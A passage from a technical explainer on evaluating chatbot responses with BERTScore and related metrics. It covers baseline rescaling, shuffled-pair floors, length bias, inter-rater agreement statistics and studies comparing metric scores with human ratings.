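Greedy matching then raises the score further, because BERTScore averages only the largest cosine in each row or column of the table. Suppose the cosines between two unrelated sentences average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If they were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 12 would average about 0.83, and the largest of 40 about 0.86. Real cosines aren't independent, but taking the maximum still raises the average. Unrelated sentences also tend to share full stops and words like "the", which give some tokens a close match.

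### Baseline rescaling

To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version in which the average random pair scores 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. Let $b$ be the average raw score of random pairs. A linear change of scale has the form $\alpha x + \beta$, so the two conditions are $\alpha b + \beta = 0$ and $\alpha + \beta = 1$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $\alpha = 1/(1-b)$, and the rescaled score is

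$$x' = \frac{x - b}{1 - b}$$

Zhang and colleagues estimated $b$ by pairing random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Their paper reports a million pairs and the BERTScore note reports half a million, but either is enough. Each combination of language, encoder and layer has its own baseline, with separate values for precision, recall and F1. On the German-to-English translations from WMT18, rescaling lowers the average score from 0.931 to 0.576.

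Rescaling cannot change a ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. If one response scores $x$ and another has a lower score $y$, the difference between their rescaled scores, $x' - y' = (x - y)/(1-b)$, is still positive. Pearson correlation with human ratings stays the same too.

Rescaling BERTScore against a baseline changes the percentage difference between scores. With a baseline of 0.82, raw scores of 0.85 and 0.86 become 0.167 and 0.222. The second score is about 1 per cent higher before rescaling and 33 per cent higher afterwards, but neither percentage measures how much better the response is. Rescaling also matters when researchers average BERTScore with other metrics. With this baseline, it makes differences in BERTScore 5.6 times as large, so BERTScore has far more influence on the average.

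The other limitation is that rescaling comes after the matching, so it leaves the vectors unchanged. The few oversized entries affect which pairs look similar as well as how high the scores are. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed three entries from the last layer of RoBERTa-base, the new cosines accounted for only 30 per cent of the variation in the old ones.

In *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) subtracted the average token vector from each token's vector before calculating cosines. This changes some cosines more than others, so it can change rankings. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, it raised the Pearson correlation with their ratings from 0.585 to 0.671 for averaged RoBERTa-large vectors and from 0.545 to 0.577 for MoverScore.

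Timkey and van Schijndel also divided each entry by its standard deviation. This improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, and the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. The drop that Zhang and colleagues saw in the final layers may therefore come from a few oversized entries rather than a loss of meaning. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) traces cosine's weakness to such entries across nineteen encoders and finds that measures based on the entries' rank order do better where crowding is severe.

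Another option is to convert cosines into the ratings people would give. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) fits a curve for each encoder that does this without reversing the order of any two scores. On two datasets with different sentences and rating instructions, the converted scores were too low for every encoder, so they remained comparable between encoders. A chatbot developer would need to fit the curve to ratings of similar responses, and it would still predict resemblance to the reference rather than quality.

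### The shuffled-pair baseline

A rescaled score of 0 corresponds to random web sentences compared one to one. Chatbot tests often differ from that, so it is better to measure how mismatched responses score on the test set itself. The shuffled-pair baseline does this by comparing each response with the references for a different context.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) used this method on questions from r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask for opinions and experiences. They sampled 15,000 popular questions from September 2025 and had five small open models (7 to 10 billion parameters) answer each in under 50 words. They dropped every question on which any model refused or mentioned being an AI, which left 11,528. The references were the direct replies on Reddit, with a median of 14 per question and a mean of 56.

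For BERTScore, Krishnappa and colleagues kept each answer's highest score against any reply. Mistral-7B had an average raw F1 of 0.8559. The published raw and rescaled scores imply a baseline of about 0.8173, so the rescaled score is

$$\frac{0.8559 - 0.8173}{1 - 0.8173} = \frac{0.0386}{0.1827} = 0.211$$

They then shuffled each model's answers so that no answer was paired with its own question. The shuffled answers had an average raw F1 of 0.8425 across the five models, or 0.138 after rescaling. An answer to the wrong question therefore scores, on average, well over half of Mistral's 0.211.

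The floor is above zero mainly because the program compares each answer with all the replies to a question, often 14 or more, and keeps the best score. The baseline from web pages uses only one reference per sentence. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the scores instead of keeping the best one, the five models' shuffled scores ranged from −0.015 to 0.026, very close to zero, where rescaling should put them. The shared style of Reddit posts seems to raise the floor very little. Shared style could raise it more for a customer service chatbot whose replies all open with the same greeting.

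A floor therefore applies only to the number of references and the combining rule used to compute it. Someone who keeps a response's highest score against five references needs to compute the floor by shuffling the references in sets of five.

### Telling related from unrelated, and one chatbot from another

Krishnappa and colleagues asked two things of each metric: does it separate real pairs from shuffled ones, and does it separate the five models? They measured both with Cohen's $d$, which expresses a difference in units of its own variability. For paired scores, take the difference $\Delta$ for each question, such as the real score minus the shuffled score. Then

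$$d = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so $d$ is 2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Rescaling leaves $d$ unchanged, because it stretches the average and the standard deviation equally.

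With 11,528 questions, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of $d$ is more informative. If the differences follow a normal curve, a $d$ of 2 means that the real pair scores higher on about 98 per cent of questions. The figure falls to 79 per cent for a $d$ of 0.8 and to 54 per cent for a $d$ of 0.1, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The cosine between sentence vectors separated real from shuffled pairs very well, with a $d$ of about 2. Its average over all replies was about 0.29 for real pairs and 0.05 for shuffled ones. But it hardly distinguished the models, with no difference between any two reaching a $d$ of 0.1. BERTScore precision separated real from shuffled pairs less well, with a $d$ of only about 0.8, but it distinguished the models better, with a $d$ of up to 0.63.

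Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that the contrast comes from how sentence encoders are trained. The training gives related texts similar embeddings and unrelated texts different ones, so all on-topic answers may get nearly the same score. The researchers didn't test this explanation, which would require comparing similar encoders with and without that training.

Three LLM judges, from different developers than the five models, also rated the answers to 1,000 of the questions on a five-point scale. For relevance to the question, real answers averaged between 4.07 and 4.59, and shuffled answers about 1.2. For how well the answer reflected the Reddit replies, real answers averaged 2.85 to 3.20, and shuffled ones 1.11 to 1.18. The values of $d$ ranged from 2.0 to 3.5. The judges agreed closely, but partly because the ratings included the shuffled answers, which are easy to agree about.

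The judges barely separated the models on how well answers reflected the replies, with a largest $d$ of 0.10 to 0.16. A small $d$ between models may therefore mean that the metric misses differences in quality, or that the models differed little. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, because they had no independent ranking of the models. They also had no human ratings. A metric that beats the shuffled floor is sensitive to whether an answer belongs with its question, but an answer that belongs can still be poor.

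### How length changes the score

BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly by answer length, from shortest to longest. To control for length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line predicting score from word count across all the answers, then subtracted each answer's predicted score from its actual score. The largest $d$ between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision, and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1.

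This adjustment could remove too much. Each model has its own typical length, so if the models with short answers were also better, the line would attribute some of their quality to length. The shuffled scores provide a separate check, because a shuffled answer has no connection with the question. The table gives rescaled precision:

| Model | Average words | Real pairs | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
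|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.271 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.254 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.191 | 0.080 | 0.11 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 0.169 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.167 | 0.064 | 0.10 |

Shuffled precision falls steadily as answers get longer. Qwen's real score is 0.104 higher than Llama's, but about 0.08 of that gap remains when their answers are paired with other questions. Subtracting each model's own floor leaves a gap of about 0.03. Most of Qwen's apparent lead is therefore unrelated to how well it answered, which supports the length explanation.

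Short answers have an advantage when there are many references. When asked which app or site people had been using just before Reddit, Qwen answered "I was on Facebook." Somebody probably wrote nearly the same thing, and one such reply is enough for high precision. A longer answer with an explanation contains many tokens that no single reply covers. Recall should favour the longer answers, but on shuffled pairs it averaged −0.002 for Qwen and 0.005 for Llama over all replies, far too small a difference to offset precision in F1.

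MoverScore seemed to avoid the problem. Its largest $d$ between models was 0.37, and controlling for length only reduced it to 0.34. Krishnappa and colleagues interpreted this as real variation between the models. But the two models furthest apart, Qwen and Granite, differed by 0.013 on real question-answer pairs and by about 0.006 on shuffled ones, so nearly half of the gap must come from something other than how well the answers match the questions, perhaps style.

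The LLM judges had the opposite bias on relevance and rated the models with longer answers higher, with a largest $d$ of 0.40 to 0.57. Ranking these five models by BERTScore precision could therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by the judges' relevance ratings.

Long outputs also scored lower in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. In one task, models summarized laws, court decisions and government documents, and the summaries were scored using multilingual BERT as the encoder. The longer a summary was relative to its reference, the lower its BERTScore F1 tended to be, with a Spearman correlation of −0.37. The correlation between length and factual correctness was about 0.

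An LLM judge, GPT-4o Mini, scored factual correctness by listing the claims in the summary and the reference and checking each list against the other. Dalerci and colleagues found that the judge extracted about as many claims from wordy summaries as from short ones, so padding didn't affect the score. BERTScore, however, includes every extra token in its precision average. GPT-OSS 120B ranked 2nd of the 39 models on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore.

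The disagreement was limited to six models whose summaries averaged more than three times the length of the references. The lower BERTScore may also have been fair, since a summary that long has partly failed at its task. In chat, whether a long response deserves a lower score depends on the request, since extra sentences might help someone who asked for advice but annoy someone who asked for the time.

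LLM judges can also mark down long texts that contain no errors. *Penalizing Length* (2025) added increasing amounts of correct text to error-free translations and scored the results with six metrics that estimate quality without a reference. All six scores fell, by up to 13.5 points out of 100 for the LLM judges. Providing references reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

### Reporting a score with its floor

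A researcher can make a BERTScore readable with a few extra calculations, none of which requires human ratings:

1. Score each response against its own references, and state whether the result is raw or rescaled.
2. Shuffle the responses of each chatbot separately so that none keeps its own context, and score them again. Use the same settings, number of references and rule for combining them. On a small test set, average several shuffles. If many users ask the same question, avoid swapping responses between those contexts, because a swapped response may be a good one.
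3. Report both averages for every chatbot, along with Cohen's $d$ for the difference.
4. Report the average length of each chatbot's responses and of the references. When comparing chatbots, repeat the comparison after adjusting for length, or on responses of similar length.

Krishnappa and colleagues recommend adding length-adjusted scores when candidates and references differ in length by more than a factor of two. That threshold is too high for comparing chatbots. In their own data, the longest answers averaged only 1.7 times the length of the reference replies, yet length accounted for most of the ranking. Differences in length between the chatbots also matter, and Llama's answers were 2.8 times as long as Qwen's.

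If subtracting each chatbot's floor or adjusting for length changes which of two chatbots scores higher, the original scores are not good evidence that either is better. A readable result for Mistral-7B would include its rescaled F1 of 0.211, its shuffled floor of 0.12, and the average lengths of 27 words for responses and 19 for references.

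## Measuring agreement with human raters

Only human ratings can show whether higher scores correspond to better responses. The correlation between scores and ratings depends on the metric, the responses chosen, the raters, and the question they are asked.

### Choosing the responses and the question

In the usual procedure, as Yeh and colleagues describe it, researchers take an existing collection of conversations, train one or more chatbots on it, generate responses to the test contexts and have people rate them. The chatbots should resemble the ones that the metric will later score. Yeh and colleagues point out that weak models break grammar rules and make simple mistakes, so a metric can distinguish their responses from a strong model's fairly easily.

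The question put to raters determines which quality a study measures. Some datasets only have ratings of how well a response fits its context, while others have an overall score or separate ratings for qualities such as how interesting the response is. A metric can agree with ratings of one quality but not another. For shortened texts, BERTScore's recall agreed with ratings of meaning, and its precision with ratings of grammar. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (2023) averages ratings of appropriateness and coherence into one number, which would hide such a difference.

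The rating scale matters too. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), raters rate their agreement with simple statements from 0 to 100. The scale avoids labels such as "poor" and "excellent", which probably make raters less consistent.

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four designs with 40 crowd workers each. On a six-point scale, ratings of readability and coherence had a Spearman correlation of only 0.10. In another design, workers scored responses relative to a human reply with a fixed score of 100. Agreement among workers was higher, but the correlation between the two qualities rose to 0.79. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the fixed score influenced the ratings, so the higher agreement may not mean better measurement. Showing raters the human reply is also risky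 in a study of a reference-based metric, because they may start to judge how closely responses resemble the reference.

### Agreement between raters

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of responses on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each rating. Suppose two raters accept or reject 100 responses. Both accept 50, both reject 30, and each accepts ten that the other rejects. They agree on 80 responses, so $p_o$ is 0.80. Each rater accepts 60 per cent, so $p_e$ is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

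Kappa can fall even when raters agree more often. If two raters judge 100 responses, both accept 85, both reject 5, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects, they agree 90 per cent of the time. Their kappa is only 0.44, because two raters who each accept 90 per cent of responses would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different proportions of good responses.

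Basic kappa also treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account, and it allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. If two raters give the first response 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 5 and 4, then $D_o$ is 0.67, $D_e$ is 4 and alpha is 0.83. By convention, researchers treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and at least 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions.

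Both statistics describe individual raters, but researchers usually compare the metric with the average rating, which is more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel. If two people's ratings have a correlation of $\rho$, the highest correlation that any metric can be expected to reach with the average of $k$ ratings is

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

This ceiling can be very low. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in photographs, and $\rho$ was 0.138. The ceiling was about 0.37 with one rating per photograph and 0.78 with ten.

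Studies differ on whether it is better to spend a fixed budget on more ratings per item or on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) got more stable rankings of translation systems by rating each item once than by rating half as many items twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found the opposite for comparisons of two models, with benefits up to 100 ratings per item.

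*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) also recommends more than the usual three to five ratings. One person usually rates many items, so the ratings aren't independent. Taking this into account in the paper's simulated comparison of two models raised the p-value, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, from 0.019 to 0.045.

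The disagreement may come from different goals. The two studies that favour more ratings measure how closely a model matches a whole pool of raters, which can include the spread of their opinions. A correlation with a metric, however, is easier to detect when a fixed number of ratings is spread over more responses. Suppose the correlation with perfectly reliable ratings would be 0.30, $\rho$ is 0.60 and there is money for 600 ratings. Rating 600 responses once each should give a correlation of about 0.23, with a standard error of 0.04. Rating 60 responses ten times each should give 0.29, with a standard error of 0.13. The first result is lower but much more clearly above zero. Some responses still need several ratings to measure how well the raters agree.

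### Liu and colleagues' survey

Before collecting any ratings, Liu and colleagues showed how easily embedding metrics can look valid. They scored several chatbots on Twitter conversations and on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help one another with an operating system. On Twitter, a neural network that picks replies from a collection averaged 0.597 on Embedding Average, while a simpler method based on matching words averaged 0.531. The 95 per cent intervals were 0.002 either side. The neural network scored higher on all three static metrics on both datasets, so higher scores seemed to indicate the better model.

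The narrow intervals show only that the difference in scores is repeatable. Average response length could also reliably separate the two models without measuring quality. The scores would count as evidence only if someone had independently established which model's responses were better.

Liu and colleagues therefore asked 25 volunteers from their computer science department to rate responses from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Each dataset had 20 contexts with five responses each:

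- one drawn at random from elsewhere in the test set
- one chosen by the word-matching method
- one chosen by the neural network
- one generated by a different neural network
- one written by a person for the survey.

The survey didn't ask about fluency, because people had originally written four of the five responses. Two volunteers agreed poorly with the rest, with kappas below 0.2, and Liu and colleagues dropped them. The median kappa was about 0.55. These were the turn-level Spearman correlations with the remaining 23 volunteers' ratings:

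| Metric | Twitter | p-value | Ubuntu | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Average | 0.226 | 0.024 | −0.139 | 0.17 |
| Greedy Matching | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.60 |
| Vector Extrema | 0.210 | 0.036 | 0.092 | 0.36 |
| BLEU, up to two words | 0.358 | < 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 0.189 | 0.06 | 0.063 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE | 0.124 | 0.22 | 0.054 | 0.59 |

On Twitter, the embedding metrics correlated weakly with human ratings, and less than a metric that counts matching words and word pairs. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings.

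Noisy ratings can't explain these results. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on both datasets. With 11 or 12 people in each group, this implies a correlation of about 0.62 between two individuals, and that a metric could reach a correlation of nearly 0.99 at most with the whole panel's ratings.

Liu and colleagues think BLEU's correlation comes from the many responses that scored 0, which would make its lead less impressive. Single-word BLEU was sensitive to length. It averaged 0.17 for responses close to the reference in length and 0.10 for those that differed by about six words or more. The volunteers rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

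The two misjudged Twitter replies, "i 'm just so happy for you" to someone sad and "makes sense. thanks!" after the exchange about seating, came from this survey. Liu and colleagues suggest that giving informative words more weight might have helped with the thank-you, and that the reply to the sad message may need a metric that takes the context into account.

The Ubuntu result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' prediction that BLEU would do better when a system only has to phrase a given message. Ubuntu is a narrow subject, but a request for technical help can have many useful answers. The researchers also suspect that the correct answers depended on technical words that the models rarely produced.

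The survey used only one reference per context, and extra references improve the correlations somewhat. It also tested only single responses, so it doesn't show that the metrics ranked whole chatbots wrongly.

### How uncertain a correlation is

With only 100 responses, the correlations are imprecise. The standard method for a 95 per cent interval converts a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent items to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, then converts the ends back:

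$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The Fisher transformation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.00 to 0.38 for a Pearson correlation of 0.20 on 100 items. For Spearman correlations, *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) multiplies the margin on the transformed scale by $\sqrt{1 + r^2/2}$, which makes the interval slightly wider. The Twitter intervals are 0.03 to 0.41 for Embedding Average and 0.17 to 0.52 for two-word BLEU. On Ubuntu, Greedy Matching's interval is −0.15 to 0.25, so it might work as well there as on Twitter.

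Even these intervals may be too narrow, because Liu and colleagues' 100 responses were not independent. Five responses shared each context and reference, so an unusual reference could affect all five scores. If each group of five carried no more information than a single response, the interval for a correlation of 0.20 would be −0.27 to 0.59, the same as for 20 independent responses. The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between that and the interval for 100.

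Bootstrapping can handle this by resampling whole contexts. A program draws 20 contexts at random from the original 20, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all five responses to each. It recalculates the correlation, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resamples whole sessions in the same way, keeping the ratings of all eight qualities together. It also calculates an interval for agreement between people, so that readers can see whether the automatic judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does.

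The choice of chatbots also adds uncertainty to system-level correlations. Deutsch and colleagues tested this on summaries by calculating 95 per cent intervals from half the systems and half the documents, then checking whether they contained the correlation in the other halves. Intervals from resampling only the documents contained it 58 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 82 to 98 per cent for intervals from resampling both systems and documents.

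These more realistic intervals are often very wide. With 16 systems and 100 documents, the interval for a version of ROUGE was −0.09 to 0.84. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) narrows such intervals by scoring every available output with the metric, including outputs nobody rated, which makes each system's average score more stable.

Comparing two metrics requires a separate test because both are evaluated on the same responses and ratings. Deutsch and colleagues recommend putting the two sets of scores on the same scale and then, for each response, swapping the two metrics' scores with a probability of one half. A program repeats this many times and counts how often the difference in correlation is at least as large as the original one. If this rarely happens, the original difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

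### How a correlation can mislead

Very bad responses can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose half the responses are nonsense, and both their ratings and their metric scores average two standard deviations below those of the sensible half. Even if scores and ratings are unrelated within each half, the overall correlation is 0.5. Such a metric can detect nonsense but can't rank the sensible responses, which is what a developer with a decent chatbot needs. Liu and colleagues' survey included random replies as well as human ones, which should have raised the correlations, so the low correlations they found are all the more discouraging.

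A few bad systems can also inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings at the system level. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) looked at 22 English-to-German translation systems, two of which were much worse than the rest. Removing those two lowered BLEU's Pearson correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. For YiSi-2, which uses embeddings to compare a translation with its source, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

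To find such outliers, Mathur and colleagues measure how far each system's human score lies from the median. They divide this distance by 1.483 times the median distance and remove systems for which the result is above 2.5. If five chatbots have average ratings of 1.0, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4, the result is about 14 for the lowest-rated chatbot and about 2 for the highest-rated, so only the lowest-rated one is removed. Outliers can also lower a correlation, when a metric wrongly gives a terrible system a high score, so it is best to report the correlation both with and without them.

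When only a few systems are compared, replacing one can reverse a metric's correlation with human ratings. In German-to-English translation, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU agreed perfectly with people on the ranking of the second- to fifth-best systems, but its correlation with human ratings was −1 for the top four.

Pooling responses from different contexts causes another problem. Some contexts are easier to answer well, so a metric can correlate positively with human scores just by giving higher scores in those contexts. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) demonstrates this with a translation metric that takes only the source sentence as input. Its pooled Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.26, higher than BERTScore's 0.20, but it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't help choose between them.

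They solve this by correlating the differences in score and rating between translations of the same sentence. When every context has the same number of responses, this is equivalent to subtracting each context's average score and average rating before pooling. The correlation then falls to 0 for the metric that uses only the source, while BERTScore's is 0.24.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence in favour of pooling. Across six datasets, including one of dialogue, pooled Pearson correlation ranked metrics more consistently than the alternatives, such as averaging the correlations calculated within each context. Those separate correlations are noisy when only four or five chatbots answer each context. But consistency alone doesn't justify pooling, because giving higher scores in easy contexts could inflate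 a metric's pooled correlation every time. Subtracting the context averages removes this inflation and keeps most of the advantage of a large pool.

### Using a weak metric to save ratings

A metric that agrees only weakly with people can't replace them, but it can reduce the number of ratings needed to compare two chatbots. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, developed a method for this and tested it on translation. For each context $j$, let $y_j$ be the difference between the two chatbots' human ratings and $m_j$ the difference between their metric scores. With $L$ rated contexts and $U$ unrated ones, the estimated difference in quality is

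$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}} (y_j - \lambda m_j) + \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} m_j$$

The second term uses the metric's scores on the many contexts that nobody rated, and the first corrects the metric's bias using the contexts that people did rate. The number $\lambda$ sets the metric's influence. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate uses only human ratings.

If unrated contexts far outnumber rated ones and $\lambda$ is optimal, the proportion of ratings saved is approximately the square of the correlation between $y_j$ and $m_j$. A correlation of 0.5 would save about 25 per cent of the ratings, but 0.2 would save only 4 per cent.

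## What agreement studies have found for BERTScore

In most studies of open-ended chat, BERTScore agrees only weakly with human ratings of single responses. The broadest evidence comes from Yeh and colleagues, who tested 23 metrics on ten sets of rated conversations. Only six of the sets include the reference responses that BERTScore needs.

### Chatbots from 2021 and earlier

The table gives turn-level Spearman correlations with the ratings on those six sets. BERT-RUBER combines similarity to the reference with a trained model's estimate of how well the response fits the context. USR also uses trained models but needs no reference. Correlations marked "n.s." are not significantly different from zero.

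| Dataset | Rated responses | BERTScore | METEOR | BERT-RUBER | USR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 300 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat | 240 | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| ConvAI2 | 600 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| DailyDialog | 300 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.13 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 300 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| DSTC6 | 40,000 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

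BERTScore averages 0.19 over the six sets and METEOR 0.21, so contextual embeddings brought no overall gain over matching words, stems and synonyms. The non-significant results don't prove that BERTScore is useless on those sets. With 300 responses, the 95 per cent interval for DailyDialog runs from about −0.01 to 0.21.

The quality of the chatbots may matter, since metrics detect a weak model's mistakes more easily. Simple models wrote the responses in TopicalChat, PersonaChat and DSTC6, and better models wrote those in the other three sets. Yeh and colleagues report that BERTScore did better than counting words on those three. The table supports this for ConvAI2, but on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues neither BERTScore nor METEOR is clearly above zero.

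Even the better models were weak by today's standards. The sets with the strongest chatbots of the time, such as Google's Meena, had no references, so they give no evidence about BERTScore.

Some of USR's lead comes from its training. Yeh and colleagues used a version trained on TopicalChat conversations. It did well on TopicalChat and PersonaChat, but on DSTC6, which uses Twitter conversations, its correlation was half of BERTScore's. Most of the 23 metrics did best on the data their creators had tested them on, possibly because the creators had trained them on similar conversations, designed them around features of that data or tuned their settings on it. BERTScore had none of these advantages, since its creators chose its settings using translations.

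Training on the same conversations is only part of the explanation. BERT-RUBER was trained on DailyDialog and reached only 0.13 there. Sai and colleagues' DEB, which reads the context, reached 0.40 on EmpatheticDialogues without training on it, compared with 0.03 for BERTScore.

BERTScore was at least steady across types of chatbot, with a correlation of 0.19 both for those that generate responses and for those that retrieve existing ones. USR's correlation was 0.15 for generative chatbots and 0.42 for retrieval chatbots.

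The system-level results look much better in places, but most come from very few chatbots. BERTScore has a correlation of −1 on DailyDialog and 1 on EmpatheticDialogues, but each set has only two chatbots, so the correlation could only be 1 or −1. On DailyDialog, nine metrics had a correlation of 1, including ADEM, an early trained metric whose turn-level correlation was just 0.07. Thirteen others had −1, including GRADE, a metric based on how topics change, even though its turn-level correlation was 0.25.

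Across four chatbots, BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 on ConvAI2 and 0 on PersonaChat. A random ordering of four chatbots would have a correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six.

The most useful system-level result comes from DSTC6. Yeh and colleagues list 11 chatbots, but there were probably 20, because the 40,000 responses divide evenly by 20 and not by 11. BERTScore's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.67, but its Spearman correlation was only 0.27 and not significant. A few chatbots with scores far from the rest could produce this gap, in which case BERTScore would have separated those chatbots from the others without ranking the others well.

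### Tasks with fewer acceptable answers

If the one-to-many problem causes the weak agreement, agreement should improve when a task leaves less room for different answers. Liu and colleagues expected this for BLEU, and Sharma and colleagues tested it on systems that turn an instruction into a sentence for a restaurant chatbot. The test predates BERTScore by two years, so its results cover only older metrics.

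Sharma and colleagues took 20 instructions from each of two datasets, DSTC2 and Restaurants. People rated five sentences per instruction: four from different programs, plus the reference. Seven of the 18 raters were dropped because they agreed poorly with the others. The three static metrics had Spearman correlations with the remaining ratings of about 0.30 on DSTC2 and 0.42 to 0.45 on Restaurants. In Liu and colleagues' survey of Twitter responses, the same metrics had correlations of 0.21 to 0.23.

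The results point in the predicted direction, but the correlations are not robust. Most sentences got the top rating of 5, which leaves few differences in quality for a metric to rank. On DSTC2, BLEU's Spearman correlation was −0.32 while its Pearson correlation was between 0.46 and 0.58, so the result depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. The references were also scored against themselves, which gives them a perfect 1 and should raise the correlations if raters liked the references.

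Sharma and colleagues attribute the better agreement on the Restaurants dataset to its second reference. Agreement was better there by Spearman correlation, but Vector Extrema's Pearson correlation was lower on Restaurants (0.29) than on DSTC2 (0.62). The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a second reference.

*Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* did include BERTScore. One of its datasets, MSDialog, comes from a forum about Microsoft products, where readers vote for helpful answers. The researchers took pairs of answers from the same conversation and checked how often each metric gave the higher score to the one with more votes. They also used Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person answers another with the help of Wikipedia sentences:

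| Metric | MSDialog | Wizard of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| BERTScore | 56.8% | 90.8% |
| METEOR | 55.7% | 94.0% |
| BERT-RUBER | 73.0% | 68.6% |

The high figures for Wizard of Wikipedia are misleading. Each pair contains a sentence that a person chose as the basis for a reply and one that the person passed over. The reference is that reply, so it usually shares many words with the chosen sentence. A metric can therefore score well by matching the reference to its source, without measuring which answer is better.

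MSDialog is the fairer test, and BERTScore does only slightly better than chance on it, perhaps because a technical question can have several useful answers. Votes are also a rough measure of quality, since they depend on who happened to read the thread.

The same study counted how many of 253 pairs of systems had significantly different scores under each metric. On MSDialog, the figure was 60.5 per cent for BERTScore and only 36.4 per cent for BERT-RUBER, although BERT-RUBER agreed with the votes far more often. A metric that separates many pairs of chatbots may therefore be measuring differences that users don't care about.

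### Medical answers

Newer studies test more capable models on harder questions. For *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected expert ratings of answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote most of the answers, but the answers to consumer health questions came from older systems entered in a 2017 competition.

Doctors wrote several reference answers for each question about skin conditions and wounds. The table uses each response's highest BERTScore against any of these references. It also includes two comparison metrics: the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs, and GPT-4o as an LLM judge with access to the references. The values are turn-level Spearman correlations.

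| Questions | BERTScore | ROUGE | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, English | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Consumer health, English | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Wounds, English | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Skin conditions, Chinese | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
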